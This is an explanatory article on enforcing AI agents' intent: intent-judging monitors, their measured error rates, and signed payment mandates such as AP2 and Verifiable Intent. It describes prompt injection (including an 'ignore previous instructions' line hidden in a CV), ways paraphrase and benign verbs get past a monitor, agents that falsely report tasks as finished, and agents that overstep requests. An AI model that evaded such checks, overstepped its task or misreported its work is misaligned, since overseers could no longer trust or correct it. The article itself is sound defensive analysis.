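# Limits of Enforcing AI Agents' Intent Through Infrastructure

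## The dispute over intent and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools on behalf of a person or an organisation. For example, an agent can book a flight with someone's card, while a chatbot only answers questions about flights. People and companies now let agents buy goods, edit files, change settings and pass work to other agents. This raises an old problem of delegation, which is how the person who handed over the authority can make sure that the agent uses it as they intended.

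Some security engineers favour intent analysis, which means judging from text (the user's instructions, the agent's plan, its explanation of a step) whether the agent's goal or action matches the purpose the user declared. Others trust infrastructure controls, which are limits that software, hardware or cryptography outside the model enforces regardless of what the model writes.

Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, stated the second view bluntly. "You can deceive, manipulate, and lie," he told VentureBeat (2026) at the RSA Conference, a large annual security meeting, in March 2026, and he called this an inherent property of language. If any sentence might be false, reading more of an agent's sentences cannot establish what the agent intends. A monitor can, however, record what the agent does on a computer, such as opening a file or contacting a server.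 Zaitsev said that observing such "kinetic actions" is "a structured, solvable problem", while judging intent is not. In TechSpective's *The Agentic Threat Surface Already Has A Defense*, he applied the same reasoning to prevention, arguing that an agent may intend to contact an untrusted server, but the harm depends on whether anything lets the connection through.

CrowdStrike sells the monitoring that Zaitsev recommends. Its Falcon sensor traces which program on a machine started which other program, and the company launched an expansion of Falcon to cover AI agents on the first day of the same conference, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike targets AI security gap with Falcon platform expansion at RSAC Conference* (2026). That doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to check whether the argument supports the slogan, and it doesn't fully do so. Text can be a lie, so it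 cannot prove a goal, but it may still be evidence about one. Zaitsev seems to agree, since his outlook for the year, in Security MEA's *CrowdStirke Highlights Key AI Threat Vectors for 2026*, calls for real-time visibility into prompts and responses as well as actions. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, later said that Hugging Face, a platform for AI models that OpenAI's agents had broken into, "was spared because of the agent's intent, not the defense", according to CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026). Kurtz meant this as a warning about weak defences, but it is also a concession that the agents' goal decided how bad the damage was.

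The payments industry has reached a related position. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard for purchases by agents, which Google has contributed to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that is writing standards for agents' transactions. One of its founding principles is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". Because a payment cannot rest only on an interpretation of a language model's ambiguous output, the principle requires "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent" for every transaction, meaning proof that the person who gave it cannot plausibly disown later. The user provides this by signing a statement of what the agent may buy. Zaitsev would set intent aside as unknowable, while AP2 keeps the term and ties it to the user's signed statement, but neither approach treats the model's own account of itself as decisive.

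*Before the Tool Call* (2026) makes the most sweeping claim on this side, describing the gap between what agents can do and what they should do as "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem". It compares today's agents to early multi-user computers that had no system of permissions. Yet it still treats purpose as part of authorisation, since the failures it lists include an industry study's finding that 90% of government organisations lack controls that bind an agent to a purpose.

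The reply to all three is that a permitted action can still defeat the purpose of the permission. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, imagine a shopping agent with a weekly grocery budget that orders an expensive blender the budget does not cover. If the blender were cheap enough to fit the budget, the order could come from the right shop, stay under the limit and fall within the authority the user granted, yet leave the user without groceries. A "food only" rule would stop the blender but allow an order of nine kilos of rice. Forrester's analysts took this side at the conference where Zaitsev spoke. In Forrester's *RSAC 2026* (2026), securing intent means assessing what the agent is trying to do against what the user asked for. People who make this reply can accept that signatures and permissions work, but they object that these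 controls don't establish whether an action serves the user's purpose.

### The working vocabulary

Suppose someone tells an agent to order the week's groceries. The language model inside the agent produces a *tool call*, a structured request that names the shop's ordering tool and fills in the product, quantity and address. Other software carries out the request. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside systems, each tool has a unique name and a description of the inputs it takes, and the model can find and invoke tools without a person choosing them. Infrastructure controls depend on the interval between the request and its effect. A component that can refuse the request during that interval is an *enforcement point*.

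When a hotel clerk checks a guest's passport to establish who the guest is, that is *authentication*. The key card that opens room 412 is *authorisation*. Its *scope* is everything the card covers and the limits on it, such as access to room 412, the gym and the street door until noon on Sunday. Proving their identity doesn't entitle the guest to enter room 413, and a stolen card opens room 412 for anyone who holds it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST that asks industry how agents should fit into existing identity systems. Under authorisation, they ask a question they don't answer: "How might an agent convey the intent of its actions?"

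A *digital signature* serves the same purpose as a parent's signature on a school-trip form, but makes tampering easier to detect. The signer's software combines the document with a secret key to produce a number. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the number came from that secret key and that no character of the document has changed since. The check doesn't show whether the signer read the document.

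*Prompt injection* is text in material an agent reads that makes the agent act against its user's wishes. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. The mechanism doesn't distinguish commands from material to read. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this.

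He prefers an older name for the weakness, the *confused deputy*, meaning a program that somebody tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), in which the deputy was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The company that ran it sold time on shared computers. The operators wanted the compiler to record statistics about its use, so they gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user typed the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

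Every permission check in that story returned the correct result. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler holding authority from both the operators and the user, when it "had no way of expressing these intents", meaning that it couldn't indicate which authority to use for which job. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler keeps one token for its statistics file and uses the user's own token for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file has no token for it and so can't give one to the compiler. Siu and colleagues regard prompt injection through outside documents as the same problem in agents. David C thinks the problem is worse for agents, because Hardy's compiler could keep the two sources of authority separate once it had the means, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable".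 He advises relying mainly on fixed safeguards outside the model, a position close to Zaitsev's.

### Wanting, saying, inferring, authorising

Hardy used "intent" to mean a program's choice between two sources of authority. Most people in the present dispute mean something else, though not all the same thing. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, offer the most useful distinctions. They exclude the user's state of mind, since no software can observe it. *Expressed intent* is the request as the user stated it in a trusted channel. *Inferred intent* is what a classifier or parser takes that request to mean. *Authorised intent* is the part of the inferred request that the organisation's standing permissions and risk rules allow. The system uses this to create a short-lived record, called an "operational intent certificate", which the enforcement point checks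 when a tool call arrives.

One of their examples is a user who asks to see the current period's records with a summary of any anomalies. Perhaps what she wants is to find out whether a colleague is padding his expenses. She doesn't mention that, so it goes no further. The system infers two kinds of action, reading and summarising, confined to records from this period, with no exporting and no changes. The agent's credentials may well allow bulk export, because other jobs require it, but for this request the system hides the export tool and refuses any attempt to call it by name. If the standing rules forbid reading those records at all, the request fails however clear it was. Zhu and Wang write the constraint as

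$$\mathcal{P}_{session}(u) \preceq \mathcal{P}_{static}(a)$$

where *u* is the request, *a* is the application through which the agent connects, and the symbol between the two policies means "no more permissive than". Interpreting the request can take authority away from the agent and can never add any.

Intent can be lost or distorted at each step. The suspicion about the colleague was left out of the request, and a classifier can misread a date or a name when it infers intent from what the user said. Since authorised intent is a portion of *inferred* intent, the system approves its own interpretation of the request. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that a certificate can therefore be too broad, exceeding what the user asked for while staying entirely within the organisation's standing permissions. They also state that the certificate does not prove the user's "latent mental intent".

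Others define intent differently. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), whoever starts the session declares the intent in advance, as a sentence describing the task and lists of permitted and prohibited resources and actions, and the system infers nothing. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) excludes the user from the definition of trusted intent, which it derives from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's design. The system then tests the user's request against those, so an agent that refuses the request may still be preserving intent. This makes sense for the customer-service agent described in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), because it deals with many people whose goals conflict, and no single customer's wishes should determine what that customer may do through it. But two products can both advertise that they check intent when one checks the agent's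 actions against the user's request and the other checks the user's request against company policy. Forrester's analysts noticed the same variation in definitions among the vendors at the conference.

### Authority, permission and purpose

It helps to set aside the word "intent" briefly and ask three plainer questions about any action: who gave the authority, what did they permit, and does the action serve the purpose for which they permitted it?

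Siu and colleagues distinguish these with the example of a support agent asked by a user to find out why he cannot log in. While reading the logs, the agent concludes that the password policy is at fault and starts rewriting password rules for other people in the organisation. The user is genuine, so his request is properly authorised, and the agent may have administrative rights, so the system may permit the change. But the user asked only for a diagnosis of his failed login, and changing other people's password rules is a different objective. Their framework therefore checks the source of a command, the task, and each action's relation to the task separately at every step. It also checks where information flows.

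Siu and colleagues also have evidence that an action viewed in isolation doesn't show whether it was authorised. AgentDojo and WASP are two sets of tests in which attackers plant instructions for agents to follow. For each of the 45 planted tasks, one author tried to write an ordinary situation in which a real user would ask for the same thing, and succeeded every time. For example, a user might forward a login code to a trusted partner, or make an outsider the owner of a software project because that person is the new technical lead. Situations invented by one person are little evidence of how common such requests are, but one plausible situation per task is enough to support the argument. Siu and colleagues use it against filters that look for malicious-sounding text. It also limits Zaitsev's proposal, because a perfect record of the forwarded code looks the same whether an attacker or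 a user asked for it. Zaitsev would add context, such as which agent started the process and how the event compares with a baseline of normal behaviour. That context helps to establish who started the process and catches unusual events, but an order for the wrong item from the usual shop would not look unusual.

In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) care most about the distinction between permission and purpose. Anyone can confirm afterwards whether an action followed the rules (its *rule conformance*), such as whether the agent exceeded the budget. Asking the user cannot confirm whether the action did what they wanted (its *intent fidelity*), because people judge a decision partly by how it turned out, and a user who accepts a result may only be putting up with it. Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a system can estimate intent fidelity but cannot verify it.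 They therefore object to the name of Verifiable Intent, a standard that Google and Mastercard developed to work with AP2, although they consider its cryptography sound.

AP2's documentation separates two questions more carefully than its slogan does. The first is what proof shows that the user authorized a particular purchase, and the second is how a merchant can be certain that the agent's request reflects what the user truly intended. A signature is good proof of authorization, but how much it shows about intent depends on what the user was looking at when signing. A user who signs for a finished basket has at least seen the goods, while one who signs a condition in advance, such as two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000, has approved only a description. The signature cannot show whether the seats the agent finds are near enough.

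## Judging an agent's goal from text

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the intent check in its coding agent, Claude Code, with an example adapted from the company's incident log. Someone tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a software project. Some branches are on the programmer's own machine and others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects those whose names match a pattern and issues a command to delete them.

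A classifier or a language model compares the task as the user stated it with the tool call the agent proposes, and scores how badly they disagree. The enforcement point blocks the call if the score exceeds a threshold and otherwise lets it through. For example, if the agent proposes an irreversible deletion of remote branches when the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, a good check would give the call a high score.

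Some monitors give the score as a number. *CURA* (2026) describes one for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The monitor sets its threshold using successful runs, to keep the false alarm rate under a chosen limit. With a limit of 10%, it caught 42.3% of failed runs and raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful ones. It scores the agent's behaviour rather than its stated goal, but a threshold works the same way for both.

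Anthropic's judge is a language model that answers in words, so its instructions set its threshold for blocking. On the first pass, it must answer yes or no immediately and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". If it blocks an action, the same model reviews the same material again, with an instruction to reason carefully before answering. The first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of actions that overstepped the user's request. Adding the second pass reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

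### SentinelAgent's three layers

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a prototype for government agencies whose agents hand work to one another. For example, an agent that receives a citizen's claim for disability benefits might pass a subtask to a second agent. Before the second agent receives any authority, a separate service compares the description of the subtask with the citizen's original request.

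The service first searches the description for forbidden words and phrases such as "exfiltrate" and "by race". If it finds none, it passes the description to an entailment model, a small language model that takes two statements and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. Patil's first statement is that an agent has authority to pursue the citizen's goal and "performs only tasks that support this goal". The second is that the agent is now performing the subtask. Only a contradiction counts against the subtask. With this wording, the false alarm rate was 2%, compared with 18% when the model was given only the goal and subtask.

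The last layer corrects for the model's tendency to treat a change of subject as a contradiction. For example, verifying an applicant's income is a different subject from paying a benefit, even though the payment may depend on it. If the description contains a common verb such as "verify", "calculate" or "generate", and no forbidden phrase, the service overrides the model's judgment of contradiction and allows the subtask.

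Without special training, the entailment model caught 1.7% of malicious subtasks. Most were unrelated to the request rather than in contradiction with it, and the service allows subtasks that the model labels as neither entailed nor contradictory. Patil then trained the model on 190 examples of government delegation, and detection rose to 88.3%, give or take 8.5 points. That figure is an average over five rounds. In each round, the model was trained on four-fifths of the examples and tested on the other 38, which included both malicious and harmless subtasks. Training also raised the model's own false-alarm rate to 12.3%, but the override for benign wording brought it back to zero.

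The check caught 3 of 23 carefully paraphrased malicious subtasks, or 13%. Patil doesn't make clear whether the trained model was used in this test, and with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 32%. But the override gives an attacker an obvious way past the check. One of Patil's own examples of an ambiguous subtask is "Generate statistical summary of claim denial patterns", which could serve quality control or help an agency refuse more claims. It contains "generate" and no forbidden phrase, so the override would pass it regardless of the entailment model's result.

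Patil acknowledges that the same person designed the defence and the benchmark, which is another reason to treat the 88.3% as provisional. The results also list 88.3% detection for the trained check on a benchmark of 150 attacks, but that does not work out to a whole number of attacks, so the entry may only repeat the average from the training rounds. Elsewhere, Patil credits the intent check with 20 of the 150 and fixed checks on tool calls and outputs with the rest.

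### How often language-model judges are wrong

Larger language models can judge actions without special training, but their error rates vary widely with the actions they judge. Anthropic's judge had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by the company's own staff. It missed 17% of real actions that an employee had refused or a later review had flagged, but that sample contained only 52 actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

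Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the same product on 128 requests that made the goal clear but left the exact target or the acceptable damage open. Of the 160 actions that reached the judge, it let through 70.3% of those that overstepped and blocked 31.9% of those that didn't. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the workload and see no contradiction. That seems right, since most everyday commands probably leave little doubt about what the user meant. A judge's error rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how ambiguous the requests were.

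Relying on people to approve an agent's commands can be worse than relying on a judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and each came across one plainly dangerous command among the usual requests for approval. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the judge blocked 89%. Anthropic commissioned the study, and the testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own at stake.

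*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model judge with a filter of 847 text patterns on 216 coding runs, half of which included a violation such as stealing data. The judge caught 95.4% of the bad runs and raised false alarms on 5.6% of the clean ones. The filter caught 86.1% of the bad runs but also flagged 77.8% of the clean ones, because the same strings of code turn up in harmless work. Language models wrote these runs, which are tidier than real logs. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), human reviewers checked 150 of a language-model judge's verdicts on agents' conduct and confirmed 89.3%.

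A block doesn't always mean that the judge decided to block the action. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, asked one small model to give its findings and evidence along with each decision. In one run, the system blocked all 80 forbidden actions, but 58 of those blocks happened by default because the model's answer was too badly formatted for the software to read a decision in it. Only 10 of the 80 lawful actions went through. When the researchers forced the output into a fixed format, the system still blocked all 80 forbidden actions and let 71 of the lawful ones through.

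### When misuse is rare

Even a good detection rate produces mostly false alarms if few actions are bad. Take these assumptions, which are for illustration and describe no real deployment:

- Agents propose 100,000 actions.
- One action in 1,000 conflicts with the user's purpose, so 100 do.
- The check catches 88.3% of those, SentinelAgent's figure after training.
- It raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 99,900.

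The check then catches about 88 bad actions, misses 12 and raises 999 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is right is

$$\frac{0.883 \times 0.001}{0.883 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.08$$

or about 1 in 12. The table keeps the same 100,000 actions and changes the error rates.

| Error rates | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.3% detection, 1% false alarms | 88 | 12 | 999 | 1 in 12 |
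| 88.3% detection, 12.3% false alarms (the trained entailment model without the override) | 88 | 12 | 12,288 | 1 in 140 |
| 13% detection (paraphrased attacks), 1% false alarms | 13 | 87 | 999 | 1 in 78 |
| 83% detection, 0.4% false alarms (rates from Anthropic) | 83 | 17 | 400 | 1 in 6 |

Whether an alert is likely to be right depends as much on the share of bad actions as on the quality of the judge. Felicia and colleagues assume that 8.1% of runs go bad, and at that rate 60% of their judge's alerts would be right. The effect of a false alarm depends on what happens next. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way, so a false alarm normally leads to one retry. If a person had to review every alarm, they would read a dozen in the first example to find one real problem.

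### Why judges misread

Some errors occur because the request is ambiguous. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its judge correctly identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it accepted "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the history that others rely on. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Patil wrote eight subtasks that fit an innocent and a harmful purpose equally well, such as compiling data on veterans for partner organisations, which might be charities, or insurers buying the data. The untrained entailment model returned "neither" for all eight, and the trained one for six.

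*Missing context* is a different problem. The request may be clear, but the judge can't see the facts that matter. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command for clearing out and rebuilding a program. It deletes temporary files in one project, but in another, where a configuration file defines "clean" differently, it deletes the source code and its whole history. They built 102 dangerous tasks of this sort, each paired with a safe version that had the same request and command but harmless code. A language model that received the full conversation blocked the command in 61.8% of the safe versions, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

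Wu and colleagues then ran each command in a sealed copy of the project and gave the model a list of what had happened. Wrongful blocks fell to 1.0% and harm to 7.8%. When the model had to predict the effects instead, harm fell further, to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because guessing left it unsure about all of them. Facts also helped Anthropic's judge. After Apollo Research, a British safety company, attacked the judge with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave it details such as whether a code repository was public, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

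*Deceptive text* gives the judge false information. Patil's paraphrases were deceptive on purpose, but deceptive text need not involve any plan to deceive. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that said they had finished a task when records showed they hadn't. In some simulated customer-service settings, this happened in 45–48% of failed runs. Language-model judges were poor at spotting these false claims. Given a random false claim and a random true one, no combination of judge and instructions had more than a 65% chance of rating the false one as more suspicious, compared with 50% for guessing. *CURA* likewise found agents' own reports to be a poor signal of failure.

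Besides misleading a judge with false statements, text can sway its verdict through an argument or a planted instruction, even when the judge has the right facts. Anthropic therefore withholds the agent's own prose from its judge, so that the agent can't argue that the user had "implicitly approved" an action. It also withholds the results of tool calls, where an attacker's text would arrive. Adding both back made the judge worse at catching overreach. But withholding them removes some context. If an agent cancels a job by its number, for example, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Wu and colleagues instead gave their model the conversation and the results, with a warning to treat them all as evidence and obey none of it. They acknowledge that an attacker might plant text in the list of effects, but they didn't test this. They also cite earlier work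 in which published defences against prompt injection failed against attackers who adapted to them.

### Evidence without a guarantee

Zaitsev is right that language can deceive, but this supports a weaker conclusion than his contrast between solvable actions and unsolvable intent suggests. VentureBeat took his argument to mean that vendors who analyse intent are trying to solve a problem that "cannot be conclusively solved". Patil's ambiguous subtasks are enough to prove that much. If an honest agent and a dishonest one submit the same sentence, a fixed rule based only on that sentence must treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. Patil also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what programs do, but concedes that this is only an analogy, and the argument from identical sentences doesn't depend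 on it.

The text is still useful evidence. In the worked example, an alarm raises the chance that an action is bad from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 12, which easily justifies a second look but is far too little to conclude that the agent did wrong. Jing and colleagues tested whether text about authority carries information. They kept each operation fixed and changed only the evidence for it. A refund, for instance, was lawful while a delegation was active and forbidden once someone had withdrawn it. A judge that always gave the same answer would score half. Two of eight systems were right on all 160 cases. One of them later refused 174 of 767 lawful requests in a harder set that used formal permission rules, so its perfect score didn't carry over, but it was still right well over half the time.

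A judge can miss evidence that is present in the text. On customer-service tests, language models did little better than a coin toss at spotting false claims of success, while simple classifiers that weight terms by rarity scored 0.83.

Zaitsev's case is much stronger when somebody is trying to deceive. The evidence in the refund cases was genuine, but an attacker would supply misleading evidence. In the worked example, if the check detects 88.3% of bad actions and does not flag an action, the chance that the action is bad drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,500, which is reassuring. If attackers paraphrase and detection falls to 13%, the chance drops only to about 1 in 1,100, so the absence of a flag offers almost no reassurance.

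Zaitsev's argument applies most strongly to the agent's account of itself, which Anthropic already discards. It applies less to the user's instructions, because the check is normally meant to protect the user. Anthropic tried a version of its judge that received only the tool calls, which is close to what Zaitsev recommends. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions of any, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

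One result from Wu and colleagues favours Zaitsev. Once their model had the list of observed effects, it did best with the command but not the user's request. In that setup, 1.0% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the model blocked none of the safe twins. But the hidden harm in those tasks was always the destruction of a file that no part of the job required touching, which a judge can recognise as wrong from the effects alone. The judge has to read what the user said to decide whether to delete a branch that one user wants gone and another still needs.

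## Signed mandates for agent purchases

Payment companies ask the user to sign a *mandate*, which states what the agent may buy or pay and within what limits. Ordinary software then checks each purchase against the mandate. The companies prefer this to moving money based on a judge's estimate of what the user wanted.

Mastercard and Google announced a design of this kind, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), asked how anyone can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked" and nothing more. The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), is meant to provide narrower evidence that the agent's actions "were within the scope delegated by a human user". It is version 0.1, and Mastercard is still inviting contributions.

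### Three signatures on one purchase

The specification's example of a delegated purchase is "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Suppose the agent finds a racket for $239 and three cans of balls at $6 each, for a total of $257.

The first signature is made before the purchase begins. A credential provider, the firm that supplies the payment details (such as a bank), signs a record containing the user's email address, the last four digits of the card and the public key of the user's device. This record lasts about a year and contains no information about the specific purchase.

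When the user asks for the racket, their device signs the second layer, which limits the agent to buying from Tennis Warehouse and spending at most $299.99. The layer also contains the public key of the agent the user allows to act on these limits. Its checkout and payment parts must both specify the same agent key. The layer is valid for between 24 hours and 30 days.

The agent then fills a basket and signs the third layer with its own key, producing two records that are each valid for about five minutes. The record for the payment network has the final amount, the card and a transaction ID. The record for the shop has the final basket and a *hash* of it, a short string computed from the basket's contents that changes if even one character of them changes. The transaction ID must equal the basket hash, which ties the $257 payment to this particular basket.

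Anyone checking the chain uses the credential provider's public key to check the first layer, which contains the user's key. They use the user's key to check the second layer, which contains the agent's key, and the agent's key to check the third. To raise its limit, the agent would have to rewrite the second layer, but it cannot produce the user's signature on the new version.

The layers use a format called SD-JWT. A JWT (JSON Web Token) is a signed record of named fields. In the SD ("selective disclosure") version, the signer signs a hash of each field instead of the field itself. The holder can then reveal only the fields a recipient needs, and the recipient hashes each one and looks for the result in the signed list of hashes. The signer mixes a random string into each field before hashing so that a recipient can't work out a hidden field by hashing guesses. The spending limit is in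 the payment part, so the shop can check its basket without learning that the customer would have paid up to $300.

### How a bad purchase fails

Fourez describes Verifiable Intent as aligned with AP2, the open standard for agents' purchases, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out who has to check what. The merchant confirms that the basket hash matches the basket it signed, and that the basket meets every limit in the checkout part. The credential provider, and the payment network where one is involved, compare the payment with the limits in the payment part before they release the card credential. The merchant's payment processor confirms that this credential is for this basket. Applied to the racket, the checks work like this:

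| What happens | What gives it away | Who catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The total comes to $340 | The amount is above the $299.99 that the user signed | Credential provider, network |
| Someone swaps the racket after the agent has signed | The new basket has a different hash | Merchant |
| The agent tries to pay another shop | The payee is missing from the user's list | Credential provider, network |
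| A thief copies the user's signed limits and signs a purchase | The signature doesn't match the agent key in those limits | Whoever receives the purchase |
| The agent buys a child's racket from Tennis Warehouse for $60 | Nothing, unless the user signed a list of acceptable items | Possibly nobody |

The credential provider's check matters more than the merchant's for the other shop, which isn't on the user's list. An honest shop would notice that it isn't listed, but a dishonest one could skip the check. The credential provider would still withhold the card credential.

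The child's racket gets through because the specification makes software enforce only some fields. Software must check the amount, payee and merchant. Product name, brand, colour and size "provide informational context", in Mastercard's phrase. The user's signature covers these fields too, so nobody can change "adult racket" afterwards without being noticed, but the specification doesn't require any check that compares those words with what the agent bought. Fourez's own examples of what people might ask an agent for include a specific item in the right size.

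The limits also describe only the transaction. Verifiable Intent cannot express conditions in the outside world, such as whether a venue is open or an account has money in it, according to a draft posted on the website of the IETF, which publishes internet standards. The draft proposes a new family of limits for such conditions.

### Approving a basket and approving limits

Everything so far concerns what Mastercard calls *autonomous* mode, in which the user sets limits and may be absent when the agent buys. In *immediate* mode, the user reviews the finished basket, as in the specification's example, "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99". The user's device signs those exact values, and the agent only passes on the signature, which is valid for about 15 minutes. In this mode, the second layer contains no agent key, because the user isn't delegating anything, and there is no third layer.

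Immediate mode resembles *dynamic linking*, a rule that European banks have followed since 2019. Under the technical standards for the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a customer approving an online payment must see the amount and the payee, and the approval produces a code that stops working if either changes. If a customer approves €40 to a bookshop, the code can't be used to send the bookshop €400 or to send €40 to somebody else. The code doesn't depend on which book the customer ordered, though. Immediate mode goes further by tying the approval to a hash of the basket.

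Autonomous mode provides only part of what dynamic linking does. The user who wanted a racket approved a ceiling of $299.99 and never saw the final price of $257. The agent supplied that figure, and only the agent approved that specific amount. Regulators would have to decide whether a signed ceiling could satisfy the European rule. Mastercard states that it mentions the directive only for information and does not claim that the specification complies with it.

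When the user is present, the signatures may add little to an ordinary online purchase. According to AP2's documentation, a conventional checkout, in which the merchant's site communicates directly with the user's approval screen, can often replace AP2's version of immediate mode. So the case for mandates rests mostly on autonomous purchases, where the user approves limits and the agent approves the basket.

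### Open and closed mandates in AP2

AP2 has two kinds of mandate. A *Checkout Mandate* covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. A *Payment Mandate* covers the payment and goes to the credential provider, the network and the payment processor. Each has an *open* form, which contains the user's limits, and a *closed* form for one finished basket. If the user is present, they approve the closed mandates directly. Otherwise, they approve the open mandates, and the agent later signs closed ones and sends both forms together. Either way, the merchant receives a closed mandate.

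These names belong to version 0.2. Version 0.1 had an *Intent Mandate* for purchases made while the user was absent and a *Cart Mandate* for a finished basket, and older descriptions of AP2 still use those terms. One of version 0.1's examples was a request for "cool red shoes in my size". A merchant can't check a phrase like that under version 0.2, because the two limits AP2 defines for an open Checkout Mandate are a list of allowed merchants and a list of acceptable items. Someone must first translate "cool" into item numbers. AP2 allows people to define new kinds of limit, as long as each comes with an exact procedure for evaluating it.

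AP2's *Checkout Mandate* explains how the item list works with an order for one pair of shoes, in either red or blue, and one pair of socks. Red shoes with socks pass, and so do blue shoes with socks. Red shoes alone fail because the socks are missing, and both pairs of shoes with socks fail because there is one pair too many. This gets harder when a single item could satisfy two different lines of the order, since software that assigns it to the wrong line might reject a perfectly good basket. AP2 suggests treating the check as a maximum-flow problem, a standard calculation of how much can pass through a network. The basket passes if

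$$F = \sum_i q_i = \sum_j b_j$$

where $q_i$ is the quantity that line *i* of the mandate asks for, $b_j$ is the number of units of item *j* in the basket, and *F* is the largest number of units that software can pair with lines of the mandate without using any unit twice. If *F* equals the first sum, nothing is missing. If it equals the second, nothing is extra.

An item list can make some descriptive details checkable. In one of AP2's samples, the user wants a pair of gold trainers for no more than $200, and the shop's number for the item ends in "womens_9_0". The basket must contain that number, so the shop can't substitute a size 12. This works only because the shop gives each size its own number. The rule compares only the numbers, so if the agent had put the number for a size 12 next to the title for a size 9, a basket with the size 12 would have passed.

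Under AP2, the agent works out what task the user has in mind and then assembles the contents of both mandates. The details of how it works out the task are "outside of the scope of this specification". As a safeguard, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks the user expects it to buy, and the user must confirm this with a fingerprint or something similar. A merchant that finds the request too vague can also require the user to come back and confirm.

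#### Why the checks run in ordinary code

AP2 requires all validation to happen in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input, even for a merchant whose customer service is a language model. This is because AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and tells designers to treat every language model as a potential attacker. A hidden instruction on a product page may cause the agent to treat a $340 racket as within budget, but it can't affect code that compares the price of 34,000 cents with the limit of 29,999 cents.

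The user's approval needs the same protection, so AP2 requires a *Trusted Surface*, a screen that no language model may operate and that shows the user the mandate before signing.

None of this protects the agent's choice among permitted products. AP2 lists prompt injection that makes the agent "select malicious products or make poor purchase decisions" as a threat, and researchers have tested such attacks. AP2 relies on the merchant's signature to guarantee that the offer is genuine and on the limits to cap the loss, which for the racket is $299.99.

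An agent could also bypass the mandate without breaking any signatures, by leaving it out and checking out like an ordinary customer. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard designed to work with AP2, has a rule against this. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) requires the shop to refuse to complete any order without a mandate once both the shop and the agent's platform have declared support for mandates.

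#### Buying twice

A limit on one purchase is weak if the agent can reuse it. Suppose an attacker gets the agent to buy two $257 baskets from Tennis Warehouse under the same signed limits. Each basket is under $299.99, comes from the right shop and has a valid signature.

AP2 forbids this, but it places the duty on the agent, which must not present an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the merchant or processor rejected the earlier attempt. The security page applies this rule to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", which is the language model, although under AP2 everyone else should treat that model as an attacker. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. This looks like the weakest point in the design, since the second basket fails only if someone outside the agent tracks purchases made under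 the mandate.

For repeat purchases, AP2 does specify the count. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets the user set a budget, and whoever evaluates it has to add up what the agent has already spent. A new payment $a_n$ passes if

$$a_n + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} a_i \le B$$

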